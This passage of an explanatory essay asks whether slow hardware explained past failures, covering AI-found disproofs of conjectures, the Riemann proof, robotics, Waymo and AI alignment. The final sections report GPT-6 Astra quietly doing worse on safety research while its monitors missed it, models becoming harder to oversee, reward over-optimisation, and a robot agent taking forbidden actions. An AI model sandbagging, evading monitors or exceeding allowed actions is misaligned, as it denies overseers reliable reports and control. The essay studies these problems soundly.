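However, an example proves only that something is possible under the same conditions. By about 1940 physicists knew that the sun gets its energy by fusing hydrogen. The sun has the mass of about 330,000 Earths, and its gravity holds the fuel together. Engineers can't copy that, and they spent the rest of the century looking for another way to confine the fuel. Similarly, a brain doesn't show that a 1 MIPS computer can see, or that a person can write the program.

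A proof that a solution exists also doesn't show when anyone will find a practical one. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that messages can pass through a noisy channel almost without error, up to a certain speed, if the sender uses a suitable code. His proof showed that a code chosen at random would usually work, but decoding a random code takes far too long. It was 1993 before engineers built practical codes that came close to Shannon's limit. Robert Gallager had invented another suitable kind in 1960, but it needed more computing power than the machines of the time had, and almost everyone forgot about it until the 1990s.

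The lack of an example in nature is much weaker evidence in the other direction. No animal flies faster than sound.

### Two famous conjectures that were false

In 2026 mathematicians working with AI settled several conjectures that had been open for 80 years or more. At the start of that year, the conjectures' age and the number of failed attempts alone would have given little reason to expect this.

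The Jacobian conjecture dates from 1939. It concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The conjecture was that if such a map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place, it never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart. Aragon, in *One Tiny Map*, counts 87 years of partial results, failed proofs and retractions.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that came from work by the company's AI model Claude Fable. If t stands for 1 + xy, the map sends the point (x, y, z) to

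(t³z + y²t(1 + 3t), y + 3xt²z + 3xy²(1 + 3t), 2x − 3x²y − x³z).

The points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0), as anyone can check by hand. Checking that neighbouring points never map to the same point takes a little calculus. Within a day of the announcement, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed the example with a proof-checking program (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

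Tao explained why the counterexample works in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. A cubic polynomial with three different roots can be factored into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, depending on which root goes into the linear factor. The cubic alone doesn't show which pair of factors produced it, but knowing roughly where the linear factor's root was is enough to identify the pair, because the other roots are somewhere else. Multiplying the factors is therefore a map that sends nearby pairs to different cubics but sends some distant pairs to the same cubic. Surprisingly, a suitable set of these pairs has the same structure as ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao thought that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map, since more than 1,300 coefficients have to cancel out.

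Slow computers are a poor explanation for those 87 years. A PDP-10 could have checked the example in 1976, and a person with the right idea would not have needed the enormous amount of computing that went into Claude Fable. People had mostly been trying to prove something false, which cannot be done. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

The other false conjecture came from Paul Erdős, who posed more than a thousand problems. In 1946 he asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs. In a large grid with spacing 1, a point away from the edges has 12 others at distance 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4², and 16 others at distance √65. Rescaling the grid makes the chosen distance 1. Larger grids allow distances that occur in even more ways, so the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured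 that no arrangement could do much better. For any fixed ε above 0, however small, he expected the number of pairs to be below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. According to OpenAI, most mathematicians believed that grids were essentially the best possible.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. A grid point can represent a whole number plus a whole multiple of √−1. The model used larger number systems, with more roots in them, and let the systems grow without limit. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) simplified the proof and got an explicit exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10^−38. With an exponent that small, the guaranteed number of pairs per point doubles only once the number of points has about 5 × 10^36 digits, so nobody could have discovered these sets by placing points on a computer screen and counting.

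In that paper, nine mathematicians also discussed why people had missed the construction. Noga Alon thought that everyone in the field had worked on the problem at some point. But most of them had tried to prove the conjecture. Timothy Gowers had thought about the problem a little, and it "never occurred" to him to try to disprove the conjecture. According to Thomas Bloom, a mathematician would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, be willing to bet that Erdős was wrong, have faith in larger number systems, and know enough about an advanced part of number theory to see that the necessary tools existed.

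Even the right approach looked unpromising. Will Sawin pointed out that any single number system gives about the same result as Erdős's grid, so there was no early sign that a growing sequence of them would do better. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and considered letting the systems grow, but he found the idea "very scary" because such calculations are long and often fail.

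Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same experts would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them to look for one. This is plausible, but telling them to look for a counterexample would have given them the most valuable hint.

### A famous conjecture that was true

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how irregularly the prime numbers are spread out. A smooth formula estimates how many primes lie below any given number, and the hypothesis implies a tight limit on how far the true count can differ from the estimate. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and mathematicians had tried to prove it for more than 160 years, as Yates (2026) recounts in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*.

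On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities report that by the next day dozens of people had compiled it, two separate tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent checking programs had accepted it.

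Alpöge started from a simpler setting and moved to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument (both points from MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). After a first look, Tao thought the proof used "the full power" of modern work in two deep areas of number theory and geometry (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Another number theorist said it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026).

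If no much simpler proof exists, mathematicians before about 1976 had almost no chance of proving the hypothesis, so their failures were nearly worthless as evidence about whether it was true. A program's failure on a very slow machine is similarly weak evidence about whether a task is possible. Even with the theory, the proof would have taken an enormous amount of work. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day.

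Counting Navier-Stokes, three of these four famous claims were false. AI may have reached the false ones first, so this doesn't show that most long-open conjectures are false. Gowers was relieved to learn that the unit distance result was a disproof, since he could more easily imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. A wider survey, *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), collected 717 records of named open problems from papers that made substantial use of AI. Among the fully resolved ones, proofs were more common than disproofs. Trygve Nagell had already proved the oldest of these, a 1913 conjecture of Ramanujan's, in 1948, so the records should be read with some caution.

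### Problems that nobody was working on

The age of a problem is a poor measure of how often people have tried to solve it. Bloom's website collects Erdős's problems and labels each one, roughly, "open" or "solved". On 31 October 2025 it listed 685 of 1,105 as open. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), "open" meant in practice that at least one mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution and not found one.

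A Google DeepMind research agent called Aletheia then went through 700 problems with that label, and human experts checked its work. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts 13 successes. In eight of them, the problem had already been solved and Aletheia found the solution in the literature. The other five solutions were apparently new, though *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) counts only four new ones. Other AI systems had similar results. Problem 397 turned out to be a question from a 2012 selection test for China's school mathematics team, and problem 728 was open but minor and was solved with known methods.

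We can't tell from the study how many of the 700 problems stayed open through neglect. Aletheia succeeded on about 2% of them, and its failure on the rest isn't evidence that people had worked hard on them. But Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, write that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved were obscure and forgotten, and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. They name three exceptions, including the unit distance problem, that were famous and had been the subject of many papers.

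Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians, said that a mathematician picks a few questions and tries to understand them deeply, while the best independent work by AI had come from going through entire lists of problems and solving some of them. This is a good way to find neglected problems, because trying each one takes little effort.

### Telling the causes apart

A long failure can have at least four causes, and often more than one of them applies.

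| Cause | What one would expect to see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is false | Slightly altered versions are false; few people have tried to refute it | Navier-Stokes flows always stay smooth |
| An idea is missing | Barriers rule out the known methods; progress stops at the same point for years | P versus NP |
| Too little effort | Few papers; known methods work once somebody tries | Erdős problem 728 |
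| Too little computation | A known method handles small cases, and faster machines let it handle larger ones | Four-colour theorem |

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. A student proposed it in 1852. In the 1960s Heinrich Heesch worked out how a proof might reduce all maps to a long list of arrangements that a computer could check, but he could not get enough computer time. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken finished a proof of this kind in 1976, a few weeks after Moravec and McCarthy exchanged their essays. It required checking nearly 2,000 arrangements and took more than 1,000 hours of computing. Even before then, there was good evidence that computing was the obstacle, because Heesch could say what he would do with a faster machine. AI researchers of the 1970s could seldom say how they would use one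 to give a program common sense.

When a conjecture resists proof, it is hard to tell whether it is false or the proof needs a new idea. The best upper bound on the number of unit distances among n points, which grows as n^(4/3), had not improved since 1984. Gowers took this long resistance as a sign that a proof of the unit distance conjecture needed another major idea, but the conjecture had resisted proof because it was false. The obvious remedy is to put some of the effort into trying to disprove the conjecture. Arul Shankar found that most of the OpenAI model's recorded reasoning went into looking for a counterexample.

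Calculations on small cases can help too. By 2021 computers had confirmed the Riemann hypothesis for about the first 12 trillion of the points it concerns, which was fair evidence that it was true. But a related conjecture by Franz Mertens had also held for every number anyone had checked when Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985.

When people can do a task, such as recognising a cup, we can nearly rule out impossibility as the reason machines fail at it. Nobody could reasonably have explained the failure of computer vision in 1976 by saying that seeing is impossible. The remaining explanations were a lack of ideas, effort or computation, and more of one can partly make up for less of another. Gowers suggested a rough measure of a problem's difficulty. Suppose an expert could finish a proof in time t after receiving a hint of k binary digits, where one digit might mean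 "look for a counterexample". Without the hint, the expert could try all the possible hints, so Gowers proposed something like 2^k + t.

By this measure, a problem that needs a hint of 10 binary digits requires trying about 1,000 lines of attack, which a patient group or a modern AI system can do. One that needs a 40-digit hint requires trying about a trillion. As in Lighthill's arithmetic, a millionfold increase in attempts makes up for only about 20 digits of missing insight. Gowers guessed that the unit distance solution needed a fairly short hint. If he was right, the problem looked very deep but stayed unsolved mostly because too few people had tried the right approach.

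Outsiders usually can't tell how many attempts have failed, because people announce successes and keep quiet about failures. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore chose 68 conjectures in advance, from the Erdős problems that seemed hardest and most interesting in August 2026. Each AI model gets $300 and up to 72 hours per conjecture and may either prove or disprove it in Lean, so it can succeed even if the conjecture is false. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, settled two of the 68, and the other four models settled none. The failures are weak evidence that AI can't settle the other 66, because the budget was so small, but they are on record, and anyone can repeat the test with a stronger model or more money.

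## Does the hardware explanation apply to problems that are open today?

Robots can now carry computers that reach Moravec's 1998 estimate for the human brain, 100 trillion operations a second. Nvidia began selling one, called Jetson Thor, in August 2025 for $3,499, and rates it at about 2,000 trillion operations a second. That rating is for very simple operations on four-bit numbers, but a twentieth of it would be enough to match Moravec's estimate.

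Moravec thought household robots would need far less computing power. In an essay reprinted by organism.earth, he predicted small robot vacuum cleaners that map a home, and later "universal" robots that run programs for most simple chores. He expected 10 billion calculations a second, about the brainpower of a lizard, to be enough for the universal robots, and thought no great intellectual leaps would be necessary. The vacuum cleaners now exist, and laptops have exceeded 10 billion calculations a second for years, but nobody sells a robot that reliably does most simple chores on its own. Moravec's version of the hardware explanation has therefore failed for housework.

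### The Stanford Cart

Moravec's own first robot, the Stanford Cart, already needed more than a faster computer. It was an electric vehicle the size of a card table, with a television camera, and a computer drove it by radio. *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (Moravec, 1980) reports that the cart rolled a metre, stopped, took some pictures and then stood still for ten to fifteen minutes while the computer processed them. A 20-metre indoor course with three or four swerves took about five hours.

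The computer was a KL-10, which ran at about 2.5 MIPS according to *1960*, a page about the Cart on a robot history website. Five hours at that speed is 45 billion instructions, which an ordinary 2026 laptop could execute in half a second. Outdoors, the Cart avoided two obstacles and hit a third. Moravec blamed harsh light, which gave poor pictures, and shadows that moved while the Cart crept along. A faster computer would have solved the problem of the moving shadows but not the harsh light.

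Much of the delay had nothing to do with computing. One student spent 18 months building a television transmitter. The next built a radio link that sent the Cart the wrong way one time in three. Moravec drove the Cart off a ramp, spilling battery acid into the electronics. He also lost nine months to the transmitter before he got permission to buy one for $4,000, about ten times what the laboratory had ever spent on the Cart's hardware.

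Moravec also needed a new idea. His first program for avoiding obstacles tracked features in the picture as the Cart rolled forward, and it miscalculated the Cart's motion 10 to 20% of the time. The chance of getting 20 steps right in a row is only 12% with a 10% error rate, and about 1% with a 20% error rate. Moravec noticed that some small lizards he was keeping swayed their heads from side to side before pouncing on a fly. He built a device that slid the camera sideways, so that the program could compare views from several precisely known positions. This "broke the back of the problem", though the Cart now needed minutes of computing for every metre. An earlier program that only steered straight down a road had needed at most 15 seconds for each move, on an older machine.

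Moravec concluded that a robot servant or an automatic car would require "methods and processing power beyond those now existing".

### Driverless cars

Cars eventually got both. Waymo provides more than half a million driverless rides a week, and by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo counts 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Its cars were in about three crashes with serious injuries, where human drivers would have been in about 58.

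The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police than human drivers did (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The study covered about 50 million driverless miles, and the results varied by city, according to Carrier Management (2026): 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo itself reports 90% fewer crashes with injuries in San Francisco. The two studies cover different periods, but the cars may be much better at avoiding serious crashes than minor ones.

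Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, where its cars have recently had trouble. On 5 November 2026, three of them drove into an active construction closure near San Francisco, and in a separate incident one tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. Six days later, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*), and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had paused these rides once before in 2026, after similar incidents in May, but its fixes did not stop the cars from entering construction zones.

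Michie imagined surprises like these on the way to the tobacconist. Waymo reduces them by sending its cars only where it has already mapped the roads (Quartz, 2026), and remote staff help when a car gets stuck. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that for this reason "It is not autonomous driving."

Rare failures also take a very long time to measure. A car has to drive about 3 ÷ r miles without a death before we can be 95% confident that its death rate is no higher than r per mile. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did this calculation with the American rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. Waymo did not reach that distance until the middle of 2026, and as Reimer points out, it kept changing the software along the way. Faster computers can speed up simulated driving, but a simulator is little help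 with situations its designers modeled wrongly or left out.

### Robots at home

Household robots are much further behind. The humanoid robot NEO, from the company 1X, sells for about $20,000, but a person in a virtual-reality headset operates it, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). This lets us judge the robot's body separately from its program. If an operator can do a chore with NEO, its motors and hands are good enough for that chore. They were slow in late 2025, when a Wall Street Journal reporter watched an operator take five minutes to put three things into a dishwasher. NEO has since gained hands that sense touch and control their grip, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, thinks it still lacks reliable autonomy. Better mechanical parts would make such a robot faster and gentler, but would not let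 it work alone.

Data seems to matter most for getting robots to work in unfamiliar homes. The company Figure tested its humanoid robots on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes that were new to them. The robots finished the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without the company's data on human behaviour (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). This is close to a swap experiment in which only the data changes.

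AI models that learned mainly from text and pictures also do badly with robot arms. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) tested 18 configurations of leading models on ten simulated tasks. The models put cream cheese and butter into a basket in 58% of attempts, put a bowl into a drawer and closed it in 7%, and never completed two tasks that involved placing several objects. In 2025 Moo Jin Kim, Chelsea Finn and Percy Liang trained a much smaller network on demonstrations of the same ten tasks, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time. The larger models used far more computing power but had not been trained on these tasks.

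*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) reports another set of tests, in which GPT-6 Astra completed 76 of 182 manipulation tasks. Gemini 4 Argon failed all eight of its attempts at sitting down, although it found the right place in seven and, also in seven, came within 20 centimetres and tried to sit.

There is no web-sized collection of recorded object handling for robots to copy. The robotics company Generalist announced in late 2025 that it had trained a model on 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 670 million hours to read the 10 trillion words used to train a large language model. Hours of reading and hours of handling objects are not really comparable, but a gap of more than 2,000-fold suggests that robotics is still at an early stage.

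Practice in one place may not carry over to another. In the simulated homes of *HomeLoop* (2026), the AI model Gemma completed 60% of a set of tasks in the main test house and 42% of them in ten other homes. It also began taking forbidden actions, such as switching off the stove while a resident was cooking.

More computing would still help by reducing the time a robot spends waiting. In *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026), a simulated robot controlled by GPT-6.1 Sol took a median of 6.4 minutes per task and spent about 80% of its time waiting for the model. Like the Cart, it moved a little and then stood still while a computer worked. But the simulator and vision programs alone ran on 16 graphics chips, which together are more than ten times as fast as Moravec's estimate for a brain.

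### Mistakes in seeing

Robots also make the mistakes that AI models make about pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98% right on a single try. Of all the wrong answers, 73% came from misperceiving the picture, most often the position, direction or number of objects.

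People who answered an early set of the questions did best on the visual ones and worst on mathematics and rule-following, while the models did best on mathematics and worst on vision. Moravec noticed this reversal, now called Moravec's paradox, in the 1970s. The test exaggerates the models' weakness somewhat, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had failed. But in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a separate test of visual intuition, perception accounted for 53% of failures and abstract reasoning for 5%.

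Letting a model reason for longer hardly improves its vision. Kelly and colleagues measured how often a model answered all four versions of a question correctly on all four attempts at each. With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon improved from 55% to 98% on mathematics and symbol tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. If a model miscounts the mugs in a picture, further reasoning starts from the wrong number. New models do improve on vision, however. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31% by this measure, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 62%. More computing during training may have contributed, as may better training pictures or methods.

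Small error rates also matter more for robots than for chatbots. If a chore has 20 steps and the robot gets each one right 98% of the time, it finishes without a mistake in 67% of attempts. To raise that to 98%, it has to get each step right 99.9% of the time. The robot can recover from some mistakes, such as dropping a towel, but not from others, such as dropping a wine glass.

### Early AI as a warning about alignment

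The dispute over AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, resembles the hardware dispute. Some researchers think more capable AI will largely solve the problem, and others think it will make the problem worse.

In a 2008 essay on global risks, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on alignment and one of the most pessimistic, argued that early AI researchers got a reputation for failing to deliver what they promised because people easily believe they understand intelligence much better than they do. Building a star out of hydrogen is also difficult, he wrote, but astronomers don't have a reputation for promising stars and failing to deliver them. He thought the same overconfidence would be far more dangerous when people judged whether an AI was safe.

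He also argued that better hardware reduces how much people need to understand to build an AI. Evolution is the extreme case, since it produced human intelligence through enormous amounts of trial and error, with no understanding at all. But he saw no obvious reason why more computing power would give an AI good goals. Much of this has held up, because developers did build language models without knowing in detail how they work. In a 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compared the current state of alignment to alchemy, as Dreyfus had done with AI sixty years earlier.

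The overconfidence of the 1950s is a good reason to distrust anyone who promises to solve alignment by a certain date, but a weaker reason to think alignment is especially hard. Dreyfus was right about the methods of his time, but a different method later succeeded without anyone first working out a theory of intelligence. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months, so he does not think alignment is impossible. He worries that people will have to do it before they have time to write that textbook. Simon's forecasts were decades too early and the delay did little harm, but a similar delay in solving alignment could be disastrous if powerful AI arrives on time.

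### More capable AI as the solution

In July 2023 Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced a team at OpenAI that would build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person and then run it on vast amounts of compute. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the compute it had secured so far, and they gave themselves four years. Leike's main argument was that judging research is easier than doing it, so people could use an AI's ideas even if they would never have thought of them. OpenAI dissolved the team in less than a year. Leike said when he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough compute, so the plan never had a proper test.

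The plan looks more practical now than it did then. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents completed nearly half of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. Because models can learn from text, nobody has to write down everything people want as a list of rules, a task that once looked as hopeless as Bar-Hillel's encyclopedia. In 2022 OpenAI trained a small language model on people's ratings of its answers. People then preferred its answers to those of an ordinary model with more than a hundred times as many parameters.

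Ratings have a weakness, however, which is that they reward answers that look good to the person rating them. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when a program pursues such ratings too hard. They used one large network to play the part of human judges and trained smaller networks to imitate its ratings. A language model then wrote many answers to each question, and the program picked the one that a smaller network rated highest. As it chose from more and more answers, the small network's rating kept rising, but the large network's rating rose at first and then fell. The results fitted

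true rating = d × (α − β × d),

where d measures how far the selection has moved the answers away from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the true rating peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and is back to zero when d is 10. More computing spent on selection therefore made the answers worse after a point. But larger imitation networks, and more ratings to train them on, raised the peak. More compute helps if it goes into judging the answers, and can do harm if it goes only into finding answers that the judge likes.

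Alignment differs importantly from the problems of the 1970s because the same computers that help people supervise an AI also make the AI more capable. A picture of a cup, by contrast, does not become harder to recognise when someone buys a faster computer. Faster computers also help both sides in encryption, but there the defenders have the advantage, because making a key slightly longer adds little work for them and enormously more for an attacker. Nobody has shown that people supervising an AI have a similar advantage.

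Findings from 2026 give some support to both sides. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December that leading models were becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning. In November, OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that its monitors mostly missed this. An older model had shown almost no such gap. These findings raise doubts about Leike's plan, which relies on people being able to judge the AI's research. But OpenAI discovered the problem by giving the model matched tasks, described as safety research in one case and as capabilities research in the other. This experiment is inexpensive and repeatable, and it gives a numerical result. Researchers working on common sense in the 1970s seldom had experiments like that.

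### When more computing helps

Faster computers help most when somebody already has a method that improves with computation, as Heesch had for the four-colour theorem. The method also needs enough data, or a way to produce its own, as a chess program does by playing against itself. Much also depends on how easily people can tell whether an attempt worked and what happens if it failed.

| Problem | How people know an attempt worked | Cost of a failed attempt | Does the problem grow with the computer? |
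|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | The result of the game | Seconds of computing | No |
| Mathematical proof | A program checks every step | Computing time | No |
| City driving | Crash counts over millions of miles | Possibly a life | No |
| Housework | Someone looks at the room | Usually small | No |
| Alignment of present AI models | Tests, which can miss hidden behaviour | Usually small | Yes |
| Alignment of AI far more capable than people | No reliable way yet | Possibly beyond repair | Yes |

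Housework looks promising by these standards. Its main shortage is data, which companies can pay to collect. Aligning present models also looks fairly promising. Yudkowsky's pessimism is mostly about the last row. He thinks people will have to succeed on their first attempt with an AI that could overpower them, because nobody would survive a failure to try again. By contrast, California could take Waymo's cars off the freeway when a correction failed. More optimistic researchers reply that dangerous abilities will probably appear gradually, so people can learn from similar failures in weaker systems first.

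Researchers can test part of that reply by using weak AI models in place of people. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers, many of them wrong, from a much weaker model about as capable as GPT-2. On a range of language tasks, GPT-4 closed about half of the gap between the weaker model's performance and what GPT-4 could do when trained on correct answers. It closed much less of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to what alignment requires. Experiments like this are cheap to run and give a clear score, but people can rely on them only if the results still hold when the model being trained is far more capable than any person supervising it.
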